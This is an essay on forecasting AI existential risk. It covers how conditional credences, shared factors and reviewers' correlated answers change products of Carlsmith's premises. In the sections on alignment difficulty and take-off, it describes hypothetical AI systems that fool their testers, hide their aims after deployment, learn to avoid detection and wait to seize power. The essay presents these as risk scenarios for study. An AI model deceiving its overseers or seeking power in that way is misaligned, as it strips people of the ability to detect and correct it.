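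People tend to overestimate the probability of a fluent story told in one piece, and may underestimate it when the same story is told in stages. The same person can make both errors. The sizes of these errors are unknown for AI risk, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The supposed invasion clearly affected the estimates of the forecasters in the Poland question, while the supposed result in a swing state barely changed those of the Princeton students. A likely reason is that an invasion would *cause* a diplomatic break, whereas Clinton's win in Georgia would not cause a win in Ohio and would only be a sign that he was doing well everywhere. People may be fairly good at reasoning from a supposed cause to its effects but bad at asking what a supposed fact is a sign of.

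If that is right, a premise-by-premise estimate of AI risk will go wrong mainly where an earlier premise is evidence of something that also affects later ones. People can easily see that hard alignment would lead to more failures, but they are more likely to forget that a trillion-dollar failure would be evidence about oversight. Shared factors matter largely because people overlook this kind of evidence.

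### When the premises support the person who predicted them

When a premise turns out to be true, it is also evidence about whose predictions to trust. A 2023 argument on the forum LessWrong starts from the fact that forecasters usually estimate AI risk because somebody else has predicted a catastrophe. If the early premises come true, that person was right about them and a forecaster who thought them unlikely was wrong. The forecaster should then trust the other person more on the later premises, even without understanding the reasoning behind the prediction.

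A driver might think her car is in good order, while her mechanic predicts that the battery will fail, then the alternator, then the gearbox. If the first two fail, she should start to worry about the gearbox, even if she has learned nothing about gearboxes, because the mechanic has been right twice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives an 80% chance that her own view of AI is the right one to rely on and a 20% chance that a pessimist's is. Her view gives premises 1 to 3 a 10% chance of all coming true, and the pessimist's gives 60%. If they do come true, Bayes' rule for updating on evidence changes the weights:

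weight on the pessimist = (20% × 60%) / (20% × 60% + 80% × 10%) = 60%.

Say the pessimist puts premise 4 at 90% and she puts it at 30%. Her conditional credence should be 60% × 90% + 40% × 30%, which is 66%. Her own model alone would give 30%, and mixing the two views with the old weights would give 42%.

There is serious reason to think that people underestimate the probability of late premises, because it is hard to imagine a surprising world and harder to imagine being persuaded by an argument that currently seems wrong. The argument's proponent also cites a result about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple process generates an endless series of statements, an inductor that supposes the earlier ones true comes to give the next one a probability near 100%. This holds only in the limit, so the result gives no figure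 for a series of five or six premises.

How much the forecaster should defer to the pessimist depends on how far the two views disagreed beforehand. If both had given premises 1 to 3 the same probability, learning that the premises were true would leave the weights at 80% and 20%. Many optimists also predict that "there will be strong incentives to build capable AI", so the pessimist deserves little credit for being right about it. A good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Someone who foresaw fast technical progress may have no special knowledge of how governments respond to accidents. And some of the many pessimists will be right about the early premises by luck. The forecaster should therefore decide whom to defer to before the premises come true, starting now, and write down what that person predicts for each stage.

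### Ways to suppose more thoroughly

The wording of a question can lead forecasters to make the wrong kind of supposition. Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish indicative suppositions ("if this is so") from subjunctive ones ("if this were so"). The chain rule needs the indicative kind. A forecaster who is asked "If Trump has won the first four stages, how will he do in the fifth?" may revise their opinion of Trump. If the question instead begins "If Trump were somehow to win the first four stages", they may keep their old opinion and treat the four wins as luck. This is very close to the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver.

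A question about an AI premise could therefore begin, "It is 2055, and you have just learned that premises 1 to 4 are true." The forecaster would then do three things before giving a number.

1. Describe the world in which the premises came true: who built the systems, what people use them for, and what went wrong.
2. Ask what would best explain it, and write down at least two explanations that differ in what they imply for the next premise.
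3. Answer the question for each explanation, and average the answers according to how likely each explanation is *now that the premises are true*.

In the Trump case, he could have passed the first four stages because party leaders could not stop a candidate they disliked, which would help him in the last two stages as well. He could also have passed them because his rivals had split the opposing vote, which would help him less once most of them had left the race. A forecaster who wrote down both explanations in August 2015 could still have reached a low overall probability, but would have had trouble justifying 50% for each of the last two stages without judging which explanation was more likely.

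The same exercise helps with premise 5, the step from a trillion-dollar failure to the disempowerment of humanity. Perhaps the failure happened because tests could not distinguish misaligned systems from aligned ones. In that case, people still won't know which other systems to switch off, and may be relying on some of them to help with the response. Or perhaps a single reckless company deployed a system that everybody else had rejected, in which case the others have safer systems and a reason to cooperate. These explanations call for very different credences. A forecaster who goes straight from "a trillion dollars of damage" to a number may never notice that they had one of them in mind.

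None of the experiments above tested this procedure, so the case for it rests on the kind of mistake people seem to make. Forecasters can easily test themselves on shorter chains by writing down a conditional credence about next year's events, waiting to see whether the condition comes true, and, if it does, comparing their new credence with the old conditional one. A single gap may only reflect what else they learned in the meantime, but if the new credence is consistently higher, they are not supposing the condition thoroughly enough.

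### What changed when Carlsmith went above 10%

Carlsmith's own revision can be checked this way. In a May 2022 note, he raised his estimate to over 10%, still the latest figure in his report. The note gives no new credences for the premises, but simple arithmetic narrows down which ones must have changed.

| Change to the 2021 credences | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 (timelines) rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
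| Premises 1 and 2 (timelines and incentives) both rise to 100% | 9.9% |
| Premise 1 rises to 80%, premises 3 and 5 to 47%, premise 4 to 76% | 10.2% |

Faster AI progress alone is not enough to explain the change. Certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 raises the product only to 7.9%, and adding certainty about incentives raises it to just below 10%. Moderate increases in the probabilities for timelines, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment are together enough. The last row shows one such combination, but many others would also work.

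His revised figure may include the percentage point or two he adds for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. With those included, his original estimate was 6–7%, and certainty about timelines could raise it to 9–11% if these other routes also depended on APS systems. But he can hardly have become certain in 2022 about what would be feasible by 2070. With premise 1 at 85%, the same calculation gives 8–9%, so he very probably revised something else too.

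The later credences already assume premise 1, so learning *only* that it is true should not change them. If someone hears that powerful AI is feasible and then feels that alignment is harder than they had thought, they have either learned something else as well or had not properly supposed premise 1 before.

Carlsmith could well have also learned something about when APS systems will arrive. On premise 3 he remarks that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems aim for, so his 40% averages over early and late arrival dates. If APS systems will probably arrive early, there is much less time for that progress, and learning this can justify a higher probability for premise 3 as well as premise 1. Learning only that they will arrive at some point before 2070 should not change his probability for premise 3.

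The size of the rise also doesn't show that Carlsmith's first estimate was careless. In a 2023 essay, he points out that a person's current credence limits how likely they should think it is to rise to a given level. Somebody at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever be at 2%, and less than 10% likely that they will ever be at 10%. Otherwise their expected future credence would be above 1%, and they should already have raised their current one. By the same rule, somebody at 5% can allow up to a 50% chance of one day reaching 10%.

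He adds that some reasonable people should expect to become more worried, if the risk they see depends on something likely but not certain. His 2021 estimate depends on premise 1 in this way. If he learned whether that premise was true, there was a 65% chance that his product would rise to 7.9% and a 35% chance that it would fall to zero, and the weighted average of the two is the 5.1% he started with. Before publishing, a forecaster can take each premise, assume it has come true, work out the new product, and ask whether they would be that worried. If they would be far more worried than the new product implies, they should revisit the later credences.

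## Beliefs that link several premises, and how to include them

Poor oversight would make a trillion-dollar AI failure both more likely and harder to contain, so it is a shared factor for premises 4 and 5. Shared factors don't appear on the list of premises, so the forecaster has to look for them.

### Finding a shared factor

One way to find these beliefs is to list the reasons for and against each premise and see which ones recur. In his comments on his own credences, for example, Carlsmith expects regulation, legal liability, public backlash and fear of personal harm to make developers less keen to deploy systems whose alignment is uncertain, which counts against premise 3. He gives a very similar list of pressures among his reasons for doubting premise 4. On premise 5, he thinks it possible that the world "gets its act together" after a very large failure. All of these are judgments about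 how well companies and governments respond to danger, so anyone who changed their mind about that would have to change three credences.

The forecaster can test a candidate factor by imagining that they have learned the truth about it. If only one credence would change, the factor belongs inside that premise. If several would move in the same direction, the premises are more likely to come true together than a forecaster who ignored the factor would think, and if they would move in opposite directions, less likely. The factor can link premises only if the forecaster is uncertain about it. Someone who is already sure that governments will respond badly would not change their mind about governments on learning that premise 4 is true.

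Three factors pass this test for premises 3, 4 and 5, where Carlsmith's product falls most.

### How hard alignment is

Premise 3 is itself a claim about alignment difficulty, so it may seem that granting it settles the matter. But "much harder" covers a wide range, and alignment could be hard for several reasons. Carlsmith gives three that apply to few other technologies:

- Developers may not understand what they have built. Engineers design a bridge part by part from known principles, whereas machine learning searches for a system that performs well and leaves open how it does so.
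- The system may work against the tests. A plane never tries to look safer than it is, but an AI system that would gain influence by being deployed has a reason to.
- Mistakes may spread. A collapsed bridge stays where it fell, while a misaligned system that copies itself is more like a virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

Each of these also affects the later premises. Developers who don't understand a system are more likely to be wrong about what it will do once deployed, which makes premise 4 more likely. They are also less likely to repair it properly after a failure, which makes premise 5 more likely. If they penalise it for lying, for example, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. A system that can fool its testers may also hide its aims for years after deployment. Carlsmith suggests that it might wait until other misaligned systems had disrupted society enough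 to make a bid for power worthwhile, in which case one large failure could set off others.

Alignment difficulty also affects many developers at once. A widely used method that works will probably work for most of them, but if it has a hidden flaw, their systems may all fail for the same reason. After a trillion-dollar failure, people would want trustworthy AI systems to help contain the damage. Some could exist even if Premise 3 is true, since careful developers might align their systems at great expense. But the harder alignment is, the fewer trustworthy systems there will be, and the further they are likely to lag behind those built by reckless developers.

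Obvious misalignment is an important exception. If designers can't give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, Carlsmith expects few people to buy one, so he does not expect the robots to kill many cats. Premise 3 requires misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy, and obvious misalignment makes them unattractive. The belief that raises premises 3, 4 and 5 together is therefore that misalignment is hard both to fix and to detect, which is narrower than the belief that alignment is hard.

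### How competent civilization is

Civilizational competence is the ability of companies, governments and researchers to recognise a danger and act on it together. A competent society would demand better evidence before anyone deployed a powerful system, so fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy (premise 3). It would respond to small failures before they became large ones (premise 4). After a very large failure, it would be quicker to recall products, pass laws and agree on international limits (premise 5).

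Carlsmith's historical examples support different conclusions. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote in 2021. Nuclear accidents, however, helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, perhaps further than was sensible. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted that nuclear weapons would spread more widely than they have.

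These examples suggest that a society's competence depends on the kind of problem it faces. It may react strongly to a sudden accident with an obvious cause but do little about a harm that builds up from millions of small decisions. Premise 4 depends a lot on restraint before the worst has happened, when each developer adds only a little to the risk and has much to gain. Premise 5 depends more on the response to a disaster that everyone has seen. Failure at the first task is some evidence that people would fail at the second, but it would be a mistake to treat the two as the same.

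### How fast take-off is

"Take-off" is the transition from AI systems somewhat more advanced than today's to far more capable and dangerous ones. Carlsmith distinguishes several properties of take-off that people often confuse. Take-off is fast if it takes little time, discontinuous if progress is faster than past trends would predict, and concentrated if it leaves one actor far ahead of everyone else. A take-off could be fast and still follow past trends, with many developers at similar levels of capability throughout.

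A fast take-off makes premise 3 more likely because researchers have less time to turn what they learn from weaker systems into methods that work on stronger ones. It also leaves less time between the first warning shots and systems that can do enormous damage, and so less time to prevent what premise 4 describes. A lead of a few months becomes a much bigger advantage, so a misaligned system with that lead would be harder to stop, which makes premise 5 more likely.

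A slow take-off would not guarantee useful warnings. As systems become more capable, they get better at judging whether people would detect an attempt to gain power. Visible misbehaviour might become rarer even though alignment had not improved, and developers might conclude that they had solved the problem. Carlsmith adds that a system could learn why power is useful at about the same time as it learned how to avoid being caught. The period of visible misbehaviour could then be short even if AI progress overall were gradual.

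### Factors that make a later premise less likely

Visible failures can also make people more careful, so a shared factor may lower the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster thinks misaligned systems are equally likely to fail noisily or quietly. Noisy systems make frequent, clumsy attempts to gain power. They have an 80% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, but people learn from each attempt, so the chance that the systems then disempower humanity is only 20%. Quiet systems wait until they are likely to succeed. They have a 40% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but if they do, they have a 60% chance of then disempowering humanity.

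The forecaster's average credence is 60% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5. But a trillion-dollar failure is twice as likely in the noisy case, so assuming that one occurs raises the weight on that case from 50% to 67%. The credence for premise 5 should then fall to 33%, which makes the chance of both premises 20%, compared with 24% from multiplying the two averages.

The same trillion-dollar failure may also be evidence that society ignored earlier warnings, which should raise the probability of premise 5. A forecaster has to weigh one effect against the other, and knowing that the premises are correlated isn't enough to determine which is larger.

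### The exchange between Soares and Carlsmith

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that shared factors make Carlsmith's estimate much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes Carlsmith's replies.

Soares begins with the number of steps. People who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to stay near 50% at each step, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. This is only weak evidence against the 5%. Carlsmith's three-premise version also comes to about 5%, so he did not drift towards 12.5% when he used fewer steps. (He had tried to make the two versions agree, however, so the match is not much of a defence either.)

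Soares also argues that if the future follows the first one or two steps of a surprising sequence, "some underlying force" is probably driving all of them. The conditional credences for later steps should then be much higher than they first seemed, and eventually so close to 100% that splitting the rest of the story into more steps would hardly lower the overall probability.

Soares tried this on himself. His credences were 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, for a total of 77%, and 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six-premise version, for a total of about 69%. He took the eight-point gap as a sign that he too had failed to raise his later credences enough. That explains only about half of the gap, the part that comes from splitting the last step, where 95% became 95% × 95% × 100%, or about 90%. The other half comes from the premise about alignment difficulty, which he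 gave 95% in the first version and 90% in the second. Because he was certain of strong incentives, that premise has the same meaning and effectively the same condition in both versions.

Carlsmith replied that some stories do consist of separate unlikely events, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Where an underlying factor links the steps, he thinks a good version of the argument should make that factor a premise. For example, if Trump's chance of winning the nomination depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely that was and also include the cases in which he won without being one.

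Carlsmith suggested three factors that might link the premises about AI risk: fast or concentrated take-off, general civilizational incompetence, and "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general". He did not think alignment difficulty would link them in the same way, because how easy alignment is seemed to him "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense," with timelines or the quality of society's response. His best candidate for a link between alignment difficulty, timelines and society's response was therefore the possibility that Yudkowsky's general picture of AI is right.

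Such a picture is a worldview, a cluster of general beliefs that leads its holder to rate many premises as likely or many as unlikely. A worldview can link claims that have no causal connection, just as the driver had reason to worry about her gearbox once her mechanic had been right about the battery and the alternator. Because the chain rule multiplies credences, a forecaster has to account for these links as well as causal ones.

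Carlsmith is probably right that governments can't change how hard alignment is in the abstract. But premise 3 also depends on how much progress researchers have made by the time APS systems are feasible, and on how willing developers are to overlook misalignment. Both depend partly on timelines and on society's response. Soares would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. So premise 3 is linked to the other premises through real-world causes as well as through people's worldviews.

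### Whether a warning would help

The two also disagreed about what would happen after a large failure. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, because capabilities might pass through that range very quickly. On his view, premise 4 would usually come true because the catastrophe itself did more than a trillion dollars of damage, and premise 5 would then be nearly certain. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation between the two outcomes.

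Soares also expected people to waste any warning they got. He described Covid-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. If governments could not stop research that only a handful of academics defended, he saw little reason to expect them to restrain a very profitable industry.

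Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it. He thought this could lead to research bans, and even to threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be able to do that much damage and no more.

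The disagreement about civilizational competence had by then partly become a disagreement about take-off. Someone can share Carlsmith's confidence in the response to a disaster and still give premise 5 a high credence if they also share Soares's doubt that a disaster would come before it was too late to respond.

### Shared factors in arguments for survival

Soares also objected that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as something that needs many steps, while survival needs only one of them to fail. As an example of the opposite approach, he supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy, *and* the research community is competent about alignment. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at just 22.5%. (He said these were not his own numbers.)

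Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether survival requires all three. A competent research community might cope with a harder problem, for instance, or people might get lucky with less time. The example also shows that shared factors don't always raise the estimate of risk. If the 75% and 60% were estimated without assuming that the earlier conditions hold, and a generally optimistic worldview makes all three conditions more likely, the chance of survival should be higher than 22.5%.

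### An example with two worlds

The following illustrative figures are chosen to reproduce Carlsmith's credences for premises 3 to 5, but he does not endorse them. Suppose a forecaster who has already granted premises 1 and 2 considers two worlds. In the "hard" world, misalignment is difficult both to fix and to detect. In the "easy" world, ordinary training and testing mostly work. The forecaster gives the hard world a 30% weight and the easy world 70%.

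| Premise | Weight on "hard" before this premise | Credence in hard world | Credence in easy world | Conditional credence | Credence if weights stay at 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 30% | 80% | 23% | 40% | 40% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 60% | 85% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 78% | 48% | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Total, with premises 1, 2 and 6 at 65%, 80% and 95% | | | | **5.1%** | **2.1%** |

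The credence for premise 3 is 30% × 80% + 70% × 23%, or about 40%. The hard world contributes 24 of those 40 percentage points, so a forecaster who supposes premise 3 is true should raise the weight on the hard world from 30% to 24/40, or 60%. The credence for premise 4 is then 60% × 85% + 40% × 35%, or 65%. The hard world contributes 51 of those 65 points, so its weight rises to 78%, and then to 95% after premise 5.

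If the forecaster leaves the weights at 30/70 throughout, the total is 2.1%, less than half the correct figure. This mistake is easy to make because the probabilities within each world are all correct. The 35% for premise 4 in the easy world, for example, already assumes that premise 3 is true there. The forecaster has accounted for the effects of hard alignment but has forgotten to update the weights, even though hard alignment is also evidence about which world they are in.

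By premise 5, the easy world affects the total much less than its initial weight suggests. Raising the credence for premise 5 in the easy world from 10% to 20% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the total, while raising it in the hard world from 48% to 58% adds 1.0 point. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the later credences in the hard world, even though that world seemed unlikely at the start.

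Carlsmith's advice to make the shared factor a premise gives the same answer. Multiplying all six credences within each world gives 16.1% for the hard world and 0.4% for the easy one, and the weighted average is

30% × 16.1% + 70% × 0.4% = 5.1%.

The forecaster needs to add the risks from the hard and easy worlds. Someone who instead added "we are in the hard world" as a seventh premise and multiplied would get 4.8%. That estimate omits the 0.3 percentage points of risk from the easy world, just as requiring Trump to be an effective campaigner would omit the nominations he might have won without being one.

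### If the factors are separate

The example assumes that one factor affects all three premises. Carlsmith's doubts about alignment difficulty suggest a different model. Suppose premise 3 still depends on technical difficulty, but premises 4 and 5 depend only on how competently society responds. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that society is incompetent, independent of technical difficulty. The figures for premises 4 and 5 stay the same, with "incompetent" replacing "hard" and "competent" replacing "easy".

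Premise 3 now provides no evidence about society, so premise 4 stays at 50%. A trillion-dollar failure, however, is evidence of incompetence. It raises the weight on incompetence from 30% to 51%, which brings premise 5 to 29%. The total is 2.9%.

The estimate therefore changes by more than two percentage points depending on whether alignment difficulty and society's response are correlated. A forecaster who thinks the two are unrelated in the world, and who gives little weight to any worldview that predicts trouble with both, should be nearer 2.9% than 5.1%. Most people will be somewhere in between. They could use four worlds, one for each combination of the two factors, and give the world where both are bad more than the 9% that independence implies.

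Adding factors soon becomes impractical. Three factors with two settings each make eight worlds, which require 24 credences for premises 3 to 5 alone. Two to four worlds are probably enough, provided each is a combination of beliefs someone might hold.

### The general formula

The same correction can be written without listing worlds. Let X be the probability of premise 3 in whichever world is the real one, and Y the probability of premise 4 in that world, supposing premise 3. The forecaster does not know which world is real, so X and Y are uncertain. Write E[X] for the average of X over the worlds, using the forecaster's original weights. Then

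E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high in the same worlds and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. In the first example, E[X] is 40.1% and E[Y] is 50%, so their product is 20.0%. The chance that premises 3 and 4 both come true, E[XY], is 26.0%, and the covariance is the difference, 6.0 percentage points.

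Dividing both sides by E[X] gives

E[XY] / E[X] = E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) / E[X].

The left side is 26.0% / 40.1%, or 65%, which is the conditional credence for premise 4 in the table. The two match because, by Bayes' rule, supposing premise 3 is true multiplies each world's weight by X/E[X], so a world where premise 3 was twice as likely as average gets twice its old weight. Averaging Y with the new weights gives E[XY]/E[X]. So the covariance term and the change in weights are the same correction.

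To add premise 5, let Z be its probability in the real world, supposing premises 3 and 4. The forecaster treats those two premises as a single claim with probability XY and repeats the step:

E[XYZ] = E[XY] × E[Z] + Cov(XY, Z).

### The precedent in reactor safety

Reactor engineers know a simple case of this formula as the state-of-knowledge correlation. With the jumper's two chutes of a new design, X and Y are both the unknown failure rate q, and the covariance of q with itself is its variance:

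E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q).

With q equally likely to be 1% or 9%, this is 0.25% + 0.16% = 0.41%.

George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to the problem in a 1981 paper, "Pitfalls in Risk Calculations". The latest version of the US guidance listed on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website in August 2026 was *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017; PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments). Analysts who follow it first describe how uncertain each input is, then calculate the plant's risk, allowing for the correlation, and finally compare the result with the regulator's guidelines. An appendix has an example of how large the error can be if they ignore the correlation. A companion report from the Electric Power Research Institute also gives guidance on the correlation.

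Drouin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: about a model's parameters, about which model is right, and about what the model leaves out. They discuss the state-of-knowledge correlation under parameter uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the world is hard or easy is closer to model uncertainty, since AI systems behave differently in the two worlds. The guidance covers model uncertainty separately, including the case where one doubtful assumption affects several events.

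The reactor precedent supports the arithmetic, but an AI forecaster can't use it to estimate how large the covariance is. Two valves of the same make share a failure record, and analysts can use it to estimate both the average of q and its spread. Premises 3 to 5 have no such record, so the forecaster has to judge how likely each premise is in each world.

### Correcting only once

Carlsmith's credences, unlike a reactor analyst's average failure rates, are conditional. If he has supposed each premise properly, the covariance is already in them.

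Correcting for the correlation a second time would be a serious error. Suppose a critic of the forecaster in the two-world example sees 40% for premise 3 and 65% for premise 4, and adds the 6.0 points of covariance to their product because the premises are correlated. The critic would put the chance of both at 32%, when it should be 26%, because the 65% is already conditional on premise 3. Over premises 3 to 5, the correction multiplies the total by about 2.4, raising it from 2.1% to 5.1%. Applying it again would give more than 12%.

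To tell whether a forecaster who gives a credence of 65% has made the correction, someone has to ask what they think about the shared factor at each stage. In the two-world example, a forecaster who starts at 30% on the hard world should be at 78% after supposing premises 3 and 4. If they still say 30%, they have not updated and need the full correction. If they say 50%, they have updated only partly, which may be common given how poorly people did in the experiments on supposing. They should then redo the later credences with the right weights, because adding the whole covariance to a partly corrected number would overshoot.

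## Whether reviewers' and survey respondents' answers are correlated

The two-world forecaster is hypothetical. Real people rarely say what they think about a shared factor at each stage, but some publish a credence for every premise. If worldviews shape those credences, people who assign a high credence to one premise should tend to assign high credences to the others too.

### The reviewers' table

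Open Philanthropy published twelve outside reviewers' answers in a forum post, *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers include philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Nine of them gave a number for each of the six premises, and the last column below shows the product of each person's answers.

| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product |
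|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anon 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
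| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| **Average** | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | **11.2%** |

The other three left gaps. Soares merged several premises, the philosopher David Wallace gave no number for premise 6, and a second anonymous reviewer skipped premise 3. Across all twelve, the overall estimates run from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%, which is nearly four million times higher. (Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65%, well above his product, because he thinks that multiplying the stages understates the risk.)

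The nine disagree most about premise 5, followed by premise 3. They disagree least about premise 6.

### Which premises go together

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), the LessWrong post that argued for trusting whoever predicted the early premises, also calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each pair of premises. It first converted each answer, a probability p, to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%, and the gap between 0.1% and 1% is as large as the gap between 50% and 91%.

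Reviewers who gave a high number to alignment difficulty (premise 3) tended to do the same for disempowerment (premise 5). The post suggests that both answers reflect a general belief about whether things change abruptly, since abrupt change would make AI systems harder to align and harder to stop. Answers on incentives (premise 2) and high-impact failures (premise 4) were also correlated. The post suggests that these reflect a belief that incentives are powerful and that society is bad at resisting harmful ones.

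More of the 15 correlations were positive than expected by chance, but the post says to trust this "almost not at all". The sample is tiny, and the correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five of them. The post also uses filled-in numbers for the individual premises that Soares had merged. He gave 95% to each merged group, so every part of it must be at least 95% likely, and adding someone with uniformly high answers makes positive correlations more likely.

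Anyone can redo the calculation for the nine complete reviewers. Ten of the 15 correlations are then positive, which is weak evidence, since 15 coin tosses give ten or more heads about 15% of the time. The four strongest are:

| Premises | Correlation, all nine | Correlation without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.17 |

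Thorstad gave the lowest answer of the nine to premises 2, 3 and 5, and his 0.1% and 0.5% are very far from everyone else's answers on the log-odds scale. Without him, two of the four correlations disappear. The two that remain are the pairs the post picked out, which is somewhat reassuring. But with nine people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only the one between premises 3 and 5 does. The explanations in terms of abrupt change and powerful incentives are plausible, but someone could probably have thought of a plausible one for any other pair that happened to stand out.

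### Two ways to average nine reviewers

The effect on the total is easier to see without log-odds. One way to combine the nine reviewers is to average their answers to each premise and multiply the averages:

61.9% × 67.2% × 52.2% × 57.6% × 53.3% × 83.8% = 5.6%.

The other is to multiply each reviewer's own answers first and then average the nine products. That gives 11.2%, twice as much.

If the reviewers' answers were independent, the product of the average answers would be close to the average of the reviewers' individual products. For example, suppose there are two reviewers and two premises, and each premise gets 20% from one reviewer and 80% from the other. Both premises average 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. If the same reviewer gives both high answers, the individual products are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. If each reviewer gives one high answer and one low one, both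 products are 16%. When the answers are unrelated, these two cases are equally likely, and the average of 34% and 16% is 25%, the same as the product of the averages.

The same holds for nine reviewers and six premises. If each column of the table were shuffled at random, Kokotajlo might get Garfinkel's answer on timelines and Thorstad's on incentives. The average product over all possible shuffles is exactly 5.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The actual average of 11.2% is four standard deviations higher, so random pairing would seldom produce one that high. The highest possible average is about 17%, which would require one reviewer to have the highest answer to every premise, another the second highest, and so on.

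Nearly three quarters of the 11.2% comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the result depends heavily on who is in the sample:

| Reviewers included | Product of averages | Average of products |
|---|---|---|
| The nine | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| The nine, plus Soares | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| Without Kokotajlo | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| Without Kokotajlo and Lifland | 2.8% | 3.9% |

(Soares's row uses the six separate credences from his comments on the report.) The average of products is higher in every case, but the gap is much smaller when the two most worried of the nine are excluded.

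The gap comes from the same change in weights as in the two-world example, but here the weights are on the reviewers. Suppose someone starts by thinking each of the nine is equally likely to have the right view of AI.

| Premise | Average with equal weights | Average after supposing the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 62% | 62% |
| 2. Incentives | 67% | 64% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 52% | 62% |
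| 4. High-impact failures | 58% | 66% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 53% | 74% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 84% | 94% |
| Product | **5.6%** | **11.2%** |

When this person reaches premise 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 59% of the weight, up from 22% at the start. They gave that premise probabilities of 95% and 80%, so its average rises from 53% to 74%. Premise 2 is an exception, because several of the reviewers most confident about timelines doubted there would be strong incentives.

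### Froolow's survey

In 2022 a health economist who writes under the name Froolow surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common subject. Fourteen described themselves as fully or marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's closely, but he asked about the risk once artificial general intelligence exists, without the 2070 deadline, so he left timelines out of the product. He also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI.

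For each of the six steps, Froolow drew one answer at random from everyone who had answered that question, then multiplied the draws. He repeated this 5,000 times. Because he did not multiply each person's own answers together, a single result might combine one person's view of incentives with a second person's view of alignment and a third person's view of disempowerment. He took the method from a 2018 paper on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens, and used it to argue that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

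Drawing each answer separately has the same effect as shuffling each column of the reviewers' table separately. A critic on the forum gave an example with two people, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives 10% to each of six stages, which multiplies to one in a million, and Bjorn gives 99% to each, which multiplies to 94%. Someone who thinks either could be right should put the risk at about 47%. If their answers are mixed at random, the average risk is only 2.6%, because just one draw in 64 takes all six answers from Bjorn. Most of the others combine some of Aida's answers with some of Bjorn's, a set of views that no one who answered the survey holds.

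Another commenter proposed comparing the mixed totals with the totals people get from their own answers, and Froolow did so:

| Measure | Mixed answers | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some people skipped questions, so the comparison is approximate. Froolow concluded that mixing might be lowering his result by about half. He did not think this was a serious problem when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

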